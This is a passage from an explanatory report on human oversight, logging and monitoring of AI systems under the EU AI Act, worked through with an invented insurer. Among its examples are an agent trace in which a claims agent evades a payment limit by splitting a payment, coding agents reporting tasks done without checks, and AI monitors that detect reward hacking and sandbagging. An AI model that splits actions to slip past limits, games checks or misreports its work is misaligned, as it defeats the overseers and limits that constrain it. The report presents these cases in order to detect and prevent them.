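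However, reviewing fewer claims more carefully is not always better. With 80 hours a day, the insurer's staff could examine a random 400 claims for 12 minutes each or all 2,000 for 2.4 minutes each. The 400 claims would contain about 12 of the 60 errors. Even if careful reviewers caught all 12, quick reviewers of all 2,000 claims would do equally well by catching one error in five. Selective review is clearly better only if the insurer can pick out the claims where errors are more likely or more harmful, such as refusals and large payments.

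Organisations already tend to favour selective approval. In the survey for Token Security, 53% of respondents said their organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions, while 24% kept a person in the loop for most tasks. Similarly, according to IMDA, the Singaporean government's technology agency, GovTech, reduced the load on approvers by letting its coding agents run some commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do.

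Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, offer a way to reconcile the two views. They interviewed 18 senior practitioners about AI in software engineering and propose matching an agent's authority to its oversight and other safeguards. Too much authority for the safeguards creates risk, and too little creates needless friction. This is a hypothesis for others to test, but it fits the insurer's case. Approving every action is reasonable when actions are few and an error would be grave, but for minor, reversible actions it wastes attention that riskier ones need. If a system is too dangerous to run without approval and acts too fast for people to approve each action, that is a reason to slow it down or not use it.

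The organisation should choose the kind of oversight again whenever the model, the agent's permissions or the surrounding process changes. If the insurer's finance department switched to instant payments, the AI system would stay the same, but its reviewers could no longer stop a wrong payment in time. The inventory entry should also record the four-hour delay, so that nobody removes the delay without asking the overseer.

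## Logging: what to record and how to keep it

An event log is a time-ordered record of what a system and its users did. Suppose the invented insurer's system refuses a claim for a damaged roof. A reviewer who checks the refusal the same morning needs the photos and the system's reason. An analyst who checks three months later whether refusals rose after an update needs thousands of such records in the same format. If the customer sues after a year, an investigator needs an unaltered record to reconstruct the decision.

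Logs that engineers set up to find software faults may not help any of these people. Such a log can show that the program ran without an error, but the program usually runs without an error even when its decision is wrong.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and possible substantial modifications. They must also help the deployer monitor the system and help the provider carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting data on how the system performs once customers use it.

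Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The log of a CV-sorting system might therefore contain every score but not what the recruiter did with it. Article 12 does not mention that information, though a regulator could argue that an employer cannot monitor the system properly without it.

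Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period, and financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator in the third year might therefore find full documentation of how the system should work but no logs of what it did.

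The 2026 amendment moved the starting dates of these rules, as it did for the oversight duties, but did not otherwise change them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to Articles 12, 19 and 26. The official text from the European Parliament and Council confirms this, because its list of amendments goes from Article 11 to 17, then to 25 and 27.

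Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. A customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refused might not learn of the mistake for eight months, until a neighbour mentions that the same damage was covered. prEN 18229-1, the draft European standard on logging, has a better test for irreversible harm: the logs must last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The insurer could apply this test to all its claims and keep the main record of each decision for as long as the customer can complain or sue.

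### Two draft standards on logging

prEN 18229-1 belongs to the same series as the draft on human oversight and is mainly for providers. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is not yet a standard. Under the faster procedure that CEN and CENELEC announced in 2025, a draft that gets a positive response can skip the final vote, and comments then have to wait for the next version. It is unclear whether this will happen with the logging draft.

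The draft defines an event as a change in a system's state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. At the insurer, an unopened alert would count, and so would a nightly check that failed to run. The table lists the draft's main classes of event, with examples from the invented insurer that are not in the draft.

| Class of event | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Events that help people analyse hazardous situations | The system refuses emergency accommodation to a family after a fire |
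| Signs of a possible substantial modification | Staff start sending personal injury claims to a system meant for household claims |
| Events for post-market monitoring | Confidence scores fall after an update |
| Events that help the deployer monitor the system | A reviewer overrides a decision |

These titles do not settle exactly which events to log, so providers will need the full text.

The draft defines traceability too narrowly for oversight. In the context of Article 12, it means that a provider or an authority can use the logs to verify that the system worked like the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. But a system can meet both conditions and still refuse a valid claim, and logs that fit this definition would not necessarily show whether a reviewer had a fair chance to notice the error.

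prEN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging that is also unfinished, for much of the technical detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage. DIN's project page gives the planned German edition a 2026 number, but the standard does not appear to have been published yet.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 covers overseers more fully and includes a user's override among its examples of events. It describes three kinds of trigger for a log entry: normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. An entry can contain the time, the source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Providers would have to justify their choice of events and specify what the system does if the log runs out of memory. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering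 association, adds that entries should identify users where privacy permits.

The ISO/IEC draft states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. An organisation should therefore revisit its list of events to log, particularly after investigators have looked for a fact that the log did not contain.

### A complete record of one claim

Neither draft is specific to insurance. At the invented insurer, the full record of a refused claim that a reviewer later checked could look like this:

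| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of the system's decision | 12 June, 08:51:07, with time zone |
| Input reference | Claim file 7714, version 3, with five photos |
| Model and settings | Model 4.2; settings version 17, which sends claims with confidence below 0.80 to a person |
| Output | Refuse, because the roof damage comes from wear |
| Confidence | 0.91 |
| Why a person checked it | Daily random sample |
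| What the overseer saw | Screen layout 6, with the output, the confidence score and photos 1 to 3; opened photo 4 at 10:19:40 |
| State of the case | Refusal letter due to go out at 18:00, so the reviewer could still reverse the decision |
| Time spent | 11 minutes 32 seconds, from 10:14:20 to 10:25:52 |
| Overseer's decision | Override and pay €6,400 |
| Reason | Code 12, overlooked evidence: "Photo 4 shows a fresh break in the tiles" |
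| Identity | Reviewer R-031 |

If the log contained only "claim 7714, override", the insurer would know that a reviewer had disagreed with the system but not why, or what to fix. From the full record, the insurer can identify two possible faults. The system may have ignored photo 4, and the reviewer's screen didn't show that photo until the reviewer opened it. If reviewers keep citing the fourth or fifth photo in similar overrides, engineers should check whether the system uses only the first three.

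The version numbers let an investigator run the same claim through the same model again. Rerunning the claim does not replace the stored output, because some AI systems give different answers to the same input.

Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation, and asks whether the hospital could show six months later what the clinician saw, which model version was running and whether the clinician could still intervene. Royce Priem replies that what the clinician saw and whether intervention was possible are facts that exist only at that moment, so nobody can recover them later unless they were recorded at the time. Phiri claims that far fewer organisations can show this context than can show the override, but gives no figures and has developed a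 framework for such records. Priem's point holds regardless of how common the problem is.

The log should also record when reviewers agree with the system. Poland's advisers could have left classifications unchanged because the classifications were right, because nobody had time to check them or because a manager had banned overrides. The number of overrides would be the same in all three cases. Recording the time spent on each claim and the photos opened helps to distinguish careful agreement from a quick click, though the time can be misleading because a reviewer may leave a claim open without working on it.

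The reason field can discourage overrides if reviewers have to fill it in only when they disagree, because accepting the output is then faster. The insurer could offer a short list of codes with one optional line of text, and also ask for a reason in a random share of acceptances. Reviewers should record the reason when they decide because, as Mototsugu Shiraki warns in the same forum discussion, people can otherwise rewrite it to match the outcome.

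### What to record when an AI agent acts

An agent needs a linked series of records, called a trace, because it takes several steps and may pass work to other agents. For each step, the trace should contain the tool call, the permission used, the result, the person the agent acted for and the step that caused it. Suppose reviewer R-031 asks the insurer's claims agent to settle a claim for a burst pipe, which should cost €2,300:

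| Step | Cause | Agent | Tool call | Permission used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request from R-031 | Claims | Read the policy | Read policies | Completed |
| 2 | Step 1 | Claims | Ask the pricing agent for an estimate | Contact pricing agent | Completed |
| 3 | Step 2 | Pricing | Look up the repair price | Read price list | Completed: €23,000 |
| 4 | Step 3 | Claims | Pay €23,000 | Order payments | Rejected: above the €5,000 limit |
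| 5 | Step 4 | Claims | Make five payments of €4,600 | Order payments | Completed |

A list of payments would show only five ordinary amounts. The trace shows that the pricing agent returned a price ten times too high, the payment limit worked, and the claims agent then got around the limit by splitting the payment. The trace should also show that the claims agent used its own account on behalf of the reviewer, R-031. If it had used the reviewer's account, the log would suggest that R-031 had ordered the payments, and the reviewer could be blamed for them.

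In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) measured how well existing records support this kind of reconstruction. They analysed 20,577 tool calls from 45 sessions of AI coding agents between April and October 2026. In 40 of 3,548 cases (1.1%), an agent requested a change to a file but the change never succeeded. A log that recorded only requests would list all 40 as done. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a customer whose payment failed but whose file is marked "paid".

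In the same study, content records linked 24 pairs of sessions in which one used files from the other. A rule linking sessions that started within ten minutes of another's end found only 6 of those pairs. The median gap between one session changing a file and another reading it was 8.8 days. Timestamps alone are therefore a poor way to work out which agent relied on another's work, and agents should record the link when they pass work on.

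An agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence too. Of 322 tasks that agents marked as completed after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no independent check between the edit and the completed status, though some of this work may have been correct. In a separate measure, Khan and Kumar K S estimate that about 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without a check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). The raw figure depended heavily on what they counted as a check. It was 42% with their first classifier and 25% with their last.

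All the sessions came from the first author's workstation, and the same author audited the classifier, so the percentages may not apply to other organisations. Still, the study shows that a log needs separate entries for what an agent requested, what the other system confirmed and what a person or program then checked.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A log is weak evidence if the people whose work it covers can edit it unnoticed. A hash chain makes edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short value, which is always the same for the same text and almost certainly different if the text changes. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

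hash of entry *i* = H(hash of entry *i* − 1, entry *i*)

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic can show the principle. In this example, each hash is the remainder after adding the payment to ten times the previous hash and dividing by 97. For the first payment, the previous hash is zero.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €300 | Remainder of (0 + 300) ÷ 97 | 9 |
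| 2 | €900 | Remainder of (90 + 900) ÷ 97 | 20 |
| 3 | €500 | Remainder of (200 + 500) ÷ 97 | 21 |

Suppose an employee changes the second payment to €400 to hide an error:

1. An auditor recalculates the second hash and gets 5. The log says 20, so something has changed.
2. To hide this, the employee replaces 20 with 5. The third hash should now be 65, but the log still says 21.
3. The employee replaces 21 with 65 as well. The whole chain is now consistent, and the log alone no longer reveals the change.

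Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the whole chain. The auditor can still detect the change with a copy of the original final hash, 21, stored where the employee cannot change it. To keep such a copy, the insurer could send the latest hash to internal audit or an outside body every hour.

The arithmetic version is easy to cheat, since a payment of €997 gives the same second hash as €900. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Khan and Kumar K S built a SHA-256 chain of 42,398 events from their sessions, and an ordinary laptop checked all of them in 0.34 seconds. When they altered one entry in the middle, the check detected it. They did not report testing the harder case, in which someone alters an entry and recalculates the later hashes.

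A hash chain also cannot prove that an entry is true. If a reviewer enters a false reason, the chain preserves it. It cannot prove that the software logged every event either, because an event that never entered the log leaves no broken link. To find missing events, the insurer needs a second source, such as the bank's records. If those show 1,412 payments on a given day and the log shows 1,409, three are missing from the log. Claims that never led to a payment need another check. For example, the software can number claims consecutively as they arrive, so that a missing record leaves a gap.

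### Storage and personal data

The cost of storage depends mostly on whether the log copies the inputs or refers to them. At 5 kilobytes of text per claim, the insurer's 2,000 daily records would take up 10 megabytes a day, or about 1.8 gigabytes over six months. If the log also copied five 3-megabyte photos for each claim, it would grow by 30 gigabytes a day and reach about 5.5 terabytes over the same six months. A reference to the original photo and a hash of it are enough to show later that nobody has swapped it. The insurer then has to keep the original as long as the record, because the log has no copy.

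Logging can also slow a system down, and it can fail. The insurer has to decide in advance whether the system may keep working without a log. The insurer could reasonably hold new claims until logging resumes, but an insulin pump should probably keep running.

Personal data is a harder problem. Claim files contain photos of people's homes and sometimes medical details, and a complete log gives more people access to them. Agents' logs can also expose passwords. Khan and Kumar K S found 1,326 records with strings that looked like passwords or access tokens, in 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these were prompts from a person. In the rest, agents had repeated the strings in their own messages or passed them to tools.

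Their own log contained none of these strings and was only 20% of the size of the original records, partly because it left out all prompts, messages, commands and file contents. That protects privacy, but an investigator could not use such a log to find out what an agent told a customer or what a reviewer read before approving a payment.

The insurer could avoid this trade-off by keeping two stores. The log would hold times, versions, decisions and hashes in a chain. A separate store with stricter access would hold the photos, messages and reasons. When the retention period ends, staff could delete a customer's photos without breaking the chain, which depends only on the photos' hashes. For short fields, the software should add a secret random value before calculating the hash. Otherwise, someone could hash every likely diagnosis and see which one matches. If a customer complains, the insurer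 should suspend deletion for that claim until it has settled the dispute.

### Surveillance of the overseers

The record of claim 7714 also shows what R-031 opened, when, and how long the work took. Thousands of such records amount to detailed monitoring of an employee. If managers use them to rank reviewers by speed, reviewers will have a reason to rush. If managers use them to find slow workers, some reviewers will keep claims open longer than they need to. The log then becomes less useful for oversight because reviewers have adapted to it.

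Under Article 26, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace if the workers will be subject to it. It is unclear whether this covers reviewers who are subject only to the logging, but the insurer should tell them anyway. It could also replace their names with codes such as R-031 in everything an analyst sees. Only a few named people, for example in risk and compliance, could then link a code to a person, and only to investigate a specific case. A written rule should prohibit using the data in appraisals.

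The log should also cover managers. If the head of claims raises the daily target, changes the confidence setting or tells staff to override less often, the log should record the action, the time and the manager's name. Otherwise, someone investigating a scheme like Robodebt might see that many employees processed notices without proper review, but not that management had set volume targets.

### Logs nobody reads

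The survey for Token Security found that when an AI agent exceeds its scope, some organisations only log the action. Logging does not stop the action, and it leads to a response only if someone reads the entry or software raises an alert. According to the ISO/IEC draft, the value of logs likewise depends on whether people can interpret them and have a process for acting on them.

More data can make this worse, because a reviewer who has to search 200 technical entries to find one photo will probably stop looking. The insurer should therefore show reviewers a short view of the case and leave the full trace for investigators. But the short view must not leave out anything important. In the coding study, 19 of 45 sessions lasted more than 24 hours, so a tool that displayed only the last day would have hidden how they began. The developer also returned to a session 195 times after more than half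 an hour away, and each time needed to know what the agent had done and whether anyone had checked it.

The organisation should be able to say who reads each kind of log entry, how often and why. If it cannot, it should find a reader or consider not collecting the data, unless the law requires it or an investigator may need it later. The insurer can also test its log with little effort. Once a month, an employee picks a random claim from five months ago that they did not handle and tries to reconstruct the decision from the log alone. If the employee cannot find out what the reviewer saw, the insurer still has time to add the missing field before a court or a regulator asks for it.

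## Monitoring and alerts

A log is useful to an overseer only if something draws attention to the entries that matter. Monitoring can flag single cases that may be wrong, as well as trends such as a rise in errors after an update. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, Lauber-Rönsberg says that monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples, and can also start when an affected person asks for it.

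The hypothetical insurer needs both, because nobody can see a trend in a single claim, and an analyst who finds that 7% of decisions are wrong doesn't know which ones.

### Monitoring as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from background noise. For the insurer, the signal is a wrong decision, and the noise is the ordinary variation among correct ones. Each decision then has one of four results:

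| | Overseer reports an error | Overseer reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Decision is correct | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The results depend on sensitivity, which is how well the overseer can tell wrong decisions from correct ones, and on response bias, which is their tendency to report an error on given evidence. A reviewer who overrides almost everything will catch most errors even if they cannot tell wrong decisions from correct ones. The distinction matters because better evidence or training can raise sensitivity, whereas a manager can change response bias in a single meeting. The Polish managers who discouraged overrides made their advisers less willing to act on a wrong classification, but no worse at recognising one.

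Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection. For each of their three preconditions (the information is available, and the overseer notices it and reads it correctly), they describe what helps or gets in the way:

- Useful information includes outputs that differ from the usual pattern, broken rules, a valid confidence score, a conflict with an outside source, and signs that a case is unlike those the system learned from. It loses value if the overseer has to piece it together from several programs.
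- Overseers may fail to notice a warning because it disappears too soon or their attention has lapsed. Ranking alerts by importance can help.
- Overseers may misread a warning because of what they already believe, or because intervening seems costly. Clear standards for what counts as an error help here, and so does feedback on how earlier cases turned out.

An organisation should check these in order. If the insurer's reviewers never see the photo that shows a fresh break in the tiles, training them to interpret photos will not help.

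### The insurer's 242 alerts

Since the claims system's own confidence score does not give away its 60 wrong claims a day, suppose the insurer adds a separate monitor. It compares each decision with information the claims system does not use, such as weather records and past repair invoices. The monitor flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones:

- 80% of 60 wrong claims is 48 real alerts.
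- 10% of 1,940 correct claims is 194 false alarms.
- The total is 242 alerts, of which 48, or about one in five, are real.

Only a low share of the flagged claims are wrong because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 32 to one, so a monitor that wrongly flags just one correct claim in ten still produces many false alerts. The alerts are still worth having, because 242 claims chosen at random would contain only about seven errors.

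This effect grows as the AI system improves. If the claims system got only 1% of claims wrong, the same monitor would raise 214 alerts a day, and only 16 of them, or one in 13, would be real. Reviewers would have almost as much work as before but would find far fewer errors.

### Setting the threshold

A monitor of this kind usually gives each claim a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The table shows the insurer's monitor at three thresholds, with the same sensitivity in each row.

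| Threshold | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed | Alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 3% | 36 | 24 | 94 | 38% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 48 | 12 | 242 | 20% |
| Low | 90% | 20% | 54 | 6 | 442 | 12% |

The right threshold depends on what a missed error costs compared with an unnecessary check. Suppose each check costs €10 of a reviewer's time. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 148 alerts, which cost €1,480 to check and catch 12 more errors, at about €123 each. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 200 alerts and catches only six more errors, at about €333 each. The middle threshold is therefore best if a missed error does between €123 and €333 of harm on average. If the average harm is greater, the low threshold is better, provided the insurer has the staff to clear 442 alerts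 a day.

The errors behind an average can differ greatly, though. Wrongly refusing €6,400 for a roof is far worse than overpaying €50 for a window, so the insurer would do better with a low threshold for refusals and a high one for small payments. It should count harm to customers as well as its own losses, since a wrongful refusal saves it money. These thresholds are settings, so the head of claims decides on them under the responsibility matrix.

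To find out how many errors the monitor misses, the insurer has to examine claims that the monitor did not flag, and its daily random sample of 200 claims includes some of these. Without the sample, the insurer would know only what share of alerts are real, and that share could be high even if the monitor missed most errors.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means that people respond more slowly or less reliably to alarms because so many are false or unimportant. It is familiar from hospital wards, where bedside monitors sound constantly, and researchers studied related problems in aviation and industrial control for decades. An insurer can't use those older studies to determine how many alerts a claims reviewer can handle.

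Drawing on research on automation, Gaube and colleagues warn that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they find it hard to stay vigilant, and that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding quick acceptance of the system's output. Both warnings would apply to the insurer's reviewers, who find nothing wrong in four alerts out of five. After a few weeks, a reviewer may well start to assume that the next alert is false too. In signal detection theory, this would be a change in response bias, and the reviewer's ability to recognise an error might be unchanged.

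Even mild fatigue could cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. If reviewers wrongly dismissed one real alert in four, they would catch 36 of the 48 flagged errors. With the high threshold, they would catch the same number from 94 alerts instead of 242, as long as the lighter load kept them attentive. An insurer that lowers its threshold should therefore check whether reviewers correct more errors, not only whether the monitor flags more.

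The insurer can also reduce the number of alerts without changing the threshold. If a faulty update causes 300 overpayments, the monitor can group them into one alert about the update. Staff can remove alerts that have never led to action, but they should keep those that warn of rare and severe harm, because that harm could still occur.

### Drift and the population stability index

Alerts on single cases can also reveal a trend, and the number that reviewers confirm is a better sign of trouble than the number the monitor raises. After the storm, the insurer's system got about 140 claims a day wrong. If the monitor worked as well as before, it would have raised 298 alerts, only 23% more than usual, which a busy manager might overlook. But 112 of those alerts would have flagged real errors, more than twice as many as usual.

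In some fields, nobody knows for months whether a decision was right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in banking, where lenders may have to wait a year to find out whether borrowers repay. Banks therefore also check whether today's applicants resemble the people whose data they used to build their credit model. If they don't, the bank has reason to doubt the model's predictions before the first borrower defaults.

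A change in the cases a system receives, compared with the cases its developers used, is called data drift. The most widely used measure of it in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides cases into categories and compares each category's share now, *p*, with its share in the reference data, *q*:

PSI = sum over all categories of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. If no share has changed, the PSI is zero. A category that has grown and one that has shrunk both add a positive amount, so opposite changes cannot cancel out. Suppose the insurer compares the claims of the day after the storm with those of a normal day:

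| Type of claim | Normal share (*q*) | Share after the storm (*p*) | *p* − *q* | ln(*p* ÷ *q*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Storm | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| Other | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.115 |

Storm claims account for almost three-quarters of the total, so the analyst knows which claims to examine first. The PSI becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the two samples. The insurer would have this problem the first time it received a claim in a new category, such as damaged home batteries.

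### Why the cut-offs are conventions

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues trace this rule to a writer named Lewis. Other guides use different thresholds. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, counts anything above 0.2 as significant.

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) explains that these cut-offs have no statistical basis. Two samples from an unchanged population will differ by chance, by an amount that depends on the sample sizes and the number of categories. With ten categories and two samples of 100 cases, the PSI exceeds 0.338 by chance in 5% of comparisons. With two samples of 1,000, it exceeds 0.034 equally often. A fixed cut-off of 0.25 would therefore cause many false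 alarms in small samples and miss real changes in large ones.

The same method would give the insurer a limit of about 0.006 for three categories and two samples of 2,000 claims. The insurer's PSI of 0.115 is far higher, so the change is almost certainly real, but it may still be unimportant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000 customers. A standard test detects this change with confidence, although hardly any bank would need to act on it.

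Conversely, the insurer's PSI falls in the "small change" band even though its error rate rose from 3% to 7%. The index measures how much the mix of claims has changed, not how badly the system handles the new mix. A sensible cut-off therefore has to reflect the possible harm. One alternative that du Pisanie and colleagues review uses the largest relative change in any category, with a stricter limit where a wrong prediction would do more harm. At the insurer, the share of storm claims grew by 75%, which would exceed a limit of 50%.

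Such a limit is hard to choose in advance. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) points out that the reference data represent normal conditions by definition, so they contain no examples of drift that could help set the limit. An organisation can choose a better limit after drift has occurred, but that is too late to use it for the first drift.

The length of the comparison window also matters. The same medical study used 30-day windows and dated the change to the start of Massachusetts's COVID-19 state of emergency. Its monitor missed the change in 27 of 479 windows counted from that date, but in none of the 449 counted from 30 days later, probably because the early windows still contained many scans from before the emergency. At the insurer, five days of storm claims in a 30-day window would produce a PSI of only 0.004. A one-day window would show the change at once,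 and 2,000 claims a day would provide enough data.

Combining data from different places can also hide drift. *REDNET-ML* (2026) describes a system that predicts harmful algal blooms along the coast of Oman. When its developers compared the risk scores for 2025 with those for earlier years, the PSI ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 at individual plants but was only about 0.79 for all plants together. That is still well above the usual cut-offs, so the combined figure was enough to reveal this change. A smaller change could go unnoticed in the combined figure, so the insurer has good reason to calculate the PSI for each region.

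However, more comparisons also produce more false alarms. If the insurer tested 20 regions a day with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it could expect about one false alarm a day. Ba recommends a statistical correction for this.

A high PSI does not show what caused it. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everybody's credit record for a marketing campaign, every customer looks riskier although none has changed. When the PSI rises at the insurer, staff should therefore examine a larger sample of the affected claims before retraining or suspending the system.

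### Error rates by group

An overall error rate can conceal a group of people for whom the system works badly. Suppose 400 of the insurer's 2,000 daily claims are in a language other than its main one:

| Claims | Number a day | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the main language | 1,600 | 32 | 2% |
| In other languages | 400 | 28 | 7% |
| All | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

Reviewers who check one claim at a time would not notice this, because they would see about as many wrong decisions in one group as in the other. Only the error rates, which account for each group's size, show that the system is more than three times as likely to make a wrong decision for customers who write in another language.

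Finding the difference also takes time. The daily sample of 200 would contain about 40 claims in other languages and 160 in the main language, with roughly three errors in each group. One error more or less would change the smaller group's error rate by 2.5 percentage points. After 20 days, the insurer would have about 56 errors in 800 claims in other languages and 64 in 3,200 claims in the main language, and chance could hardly explain that gap. The insurer could detect it sooner by sampling more claims from the smaller group.

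Langer and colleagues stress that an organisation has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can detect unfairness. The insurer could require the system to have the same error rate in each group or to refuse the same share of each group's claims. These standards can conflict. If one group more often claims for damage that its policies do not cover, a system that made no mistakes would still refuse more of that group's claims. Equal error rates are probably the better standard for claims, but the insurer should count wrongful refusals and overpayments separately because they harm different people. The board, or a body it appoints, should choose the standard, because reviewers with different ideas of fairness would raise different alarms.

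### What each role should see

People with different roles need different views of the same data. In the hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist looks at individual outputs, while the clinical safety officer has a dashboard that summarises trends. For the insurer, the views could look like this:

| Role | What the dashboard shows | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewer | The flagged claim, the reason for the alert, the evidence, and the time left before payment or refusal | Whether to override |
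| Claims operations manager | Estimated error rate against the 4% limit, number of unopened alerts, age of the oldest one | Whether to suspend the system or move staff |
| Risk and compliance analyst | PSI by region, error rates by group with sample sizes, common reasons for overrides | Whether to investigate or report a pattern |
| IT operations | Recent updates, failed data feeds, gaps in the log | Whether to repair or restore something |
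| Board | Monthly error rate, serious errors, suspensions and their causes | Whether the remaining risk is still acceptable |

Each figure should have a benchmark next to it. An error rate of 4.5% means little to a manager who does not know the limit. It can also mislead without the sample size, since nine errors in 200 claims may be bad luck. The PSI is probably too technical for the board. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between two distributions, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category. After the storm, the overlap would be 40% + 20% + 25% = 85%, so the board could read that the mix of claims was 85% the same as usual.

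A dashboard should also show when it last received data. If the monitor fails on Friday evening, the dashboard will show no new alerts all weekend, just as it would if nothing had gone wrong. The insurer can guard against this by sending a test case through the monitor every hour and notifying IT operations if it triggers no alert.

Dashboards also leave out any system that nobody has connected to them. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that scans an organisation's existing records of AI use and automatically adds unknown systems to the inventory. The design is conceptual and would still miss tools that leave no trace in those records.

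### AI models that monitor AI agents

AI agents can produce far more text than people can read. After a swarm of agents took part in a hack in 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Its investigators used AI models for much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on them, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026).

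Hall and Thompson then tested how well such AI auditors work by asking several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, to find misbehaviour in agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score. They also caught around 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Researchers typically created the sandbagging cases by instructing a model to underperform, so the 80% figure may not hold for agents that sandbag unprompted.

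These are good results, but rare misbehaviour causes the same problem as the insurer's rare errors. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and 10 of them involve sandbagging. An auditor with these rates would flag eight of the 10, along with about 500 harmless sessions, so only one alert in 63 would be real. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

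An analyst can make such an estimate by correcting for the auditor's known error rates. If the auditor flags 8% of sessions, the true rate of misbehaviour is about 4%, because the auditor flags 80% of misbehaving sessions (3.2% of the total) and 5% of the others (4.8% of the total). The correction is less reliable when misbehaviour is very rare. If it occurs in one session in 1,000, almost all flags are false alarms, and a slight error in the assumed false-alarm rate would change the estimate by more than the true rate of misbehaviour.

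Adding a second check can make the alerts manageable. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for the company's internal use of its models. Probes first read the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. People respond to what these find. In the example of 10,000 sessions, a second model might re-examine every flagged session, confirming 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirming 10% of the harmless ones. People would then receive about 57 alerts instead of 508, and one in eight would be real. However, about three of the 10 real cases would never reach a person. The calculation assumes that the two models make different mistakes, which is less likely if they come from the same developer or read the same evidence.

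AI monitors can misinterpret what they read or miss misbehaviour, so people still need to check a sample of their results, including sessions the monitors did not flag. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that such systems might need guardrails set before they start work.

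## Overriding, reversing and stopping an AI system

An overseer who finds a wrong decision needs a way to act on it. According to the contents list published by DIN, the draft European standard on human oversight (prEN 18229-3) covers four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. These closely match the actions that Article 14 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to allow.

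### What each function requires

Disregarding an output means deciding the case without it. Suppose a reviewer at the invented insurer gets a claim with photos too dark to judge and a recommendation to refuse it. The reviewer ignores the recommendation and phones the customer. This works only if the recommendation no longer takes effect by default. If the software sends the refusal letter at 6 p.m. unless someone changes the decision, the claim is refused even though the reviewer disregarded the recommendation.

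An override replaces the AI system's output with a human decision, as when reviewer R-031 paid €6,400 on claim 7714. The software has to pass the new decision to every program that uses the old one, including those that print letters and order payments. It also has to prevent the AI system from overwriting the human decision. If the system re-examines open claims every night, it could change the payment back to a refusal a few hours later.

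Reversal undoes an output that has already taken effect. If the refusal had gone out three days earlier, the insurer would have to withdraw the letter, pay the claim and delete the refusal from the customer's record, where it might raise the price of next year's policy. The software therefore needs to record what followed from each decision. It should also let staff reverse many decisions together. After a faulty update that caused 300 overpayments, for example, they could search for every payment the new model version had ordered.

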